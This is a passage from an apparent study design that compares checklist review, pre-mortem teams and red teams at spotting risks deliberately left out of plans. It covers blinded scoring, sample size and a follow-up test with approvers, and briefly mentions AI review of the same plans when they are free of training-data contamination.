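Every team should have the same total time, since a method that uses three times as many hours ought to find more. The researchers should also ask the list-checkers to report anything missing, so that the comparison is fair to them.

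Judges who don't know which method a team used would count the valid omissions it found and its false alarms, using a matching rule fixed in advance. Teams may also find real risks the researchers didn't know about, which the judges should confirm and count separately. The researchers would record how long teams spent and how long others needed to check their findings. Confidence would be a poor measure of success, since people in several studies were confident while missing errors.

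Suppose each plan has five removed risks, and list-checkers find one on average while pre-mortem teams find two, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The trial would need about 24 teams of six for each method, or 288 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI models could review the same plans at little extra cost, provided the plans and their outcomes had never been public. Otherwise, a model might have learned about the failures in training.

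If reviewers who checked the list found as many omissions as the red teams in the same time, there would be little reason to hide the declared risks. If the red teams did better only on risks that depended on local knowledge, the benefit probably came from questioning staff, and the procedure could add that step. A second stage could test the later steps by giving the teams' findings to approvers. Half of the approvers would also receive the planner's written answer to each new risk, and the researchers would compare how often each group changed a flawed plan or needlessly delayed a sound one.
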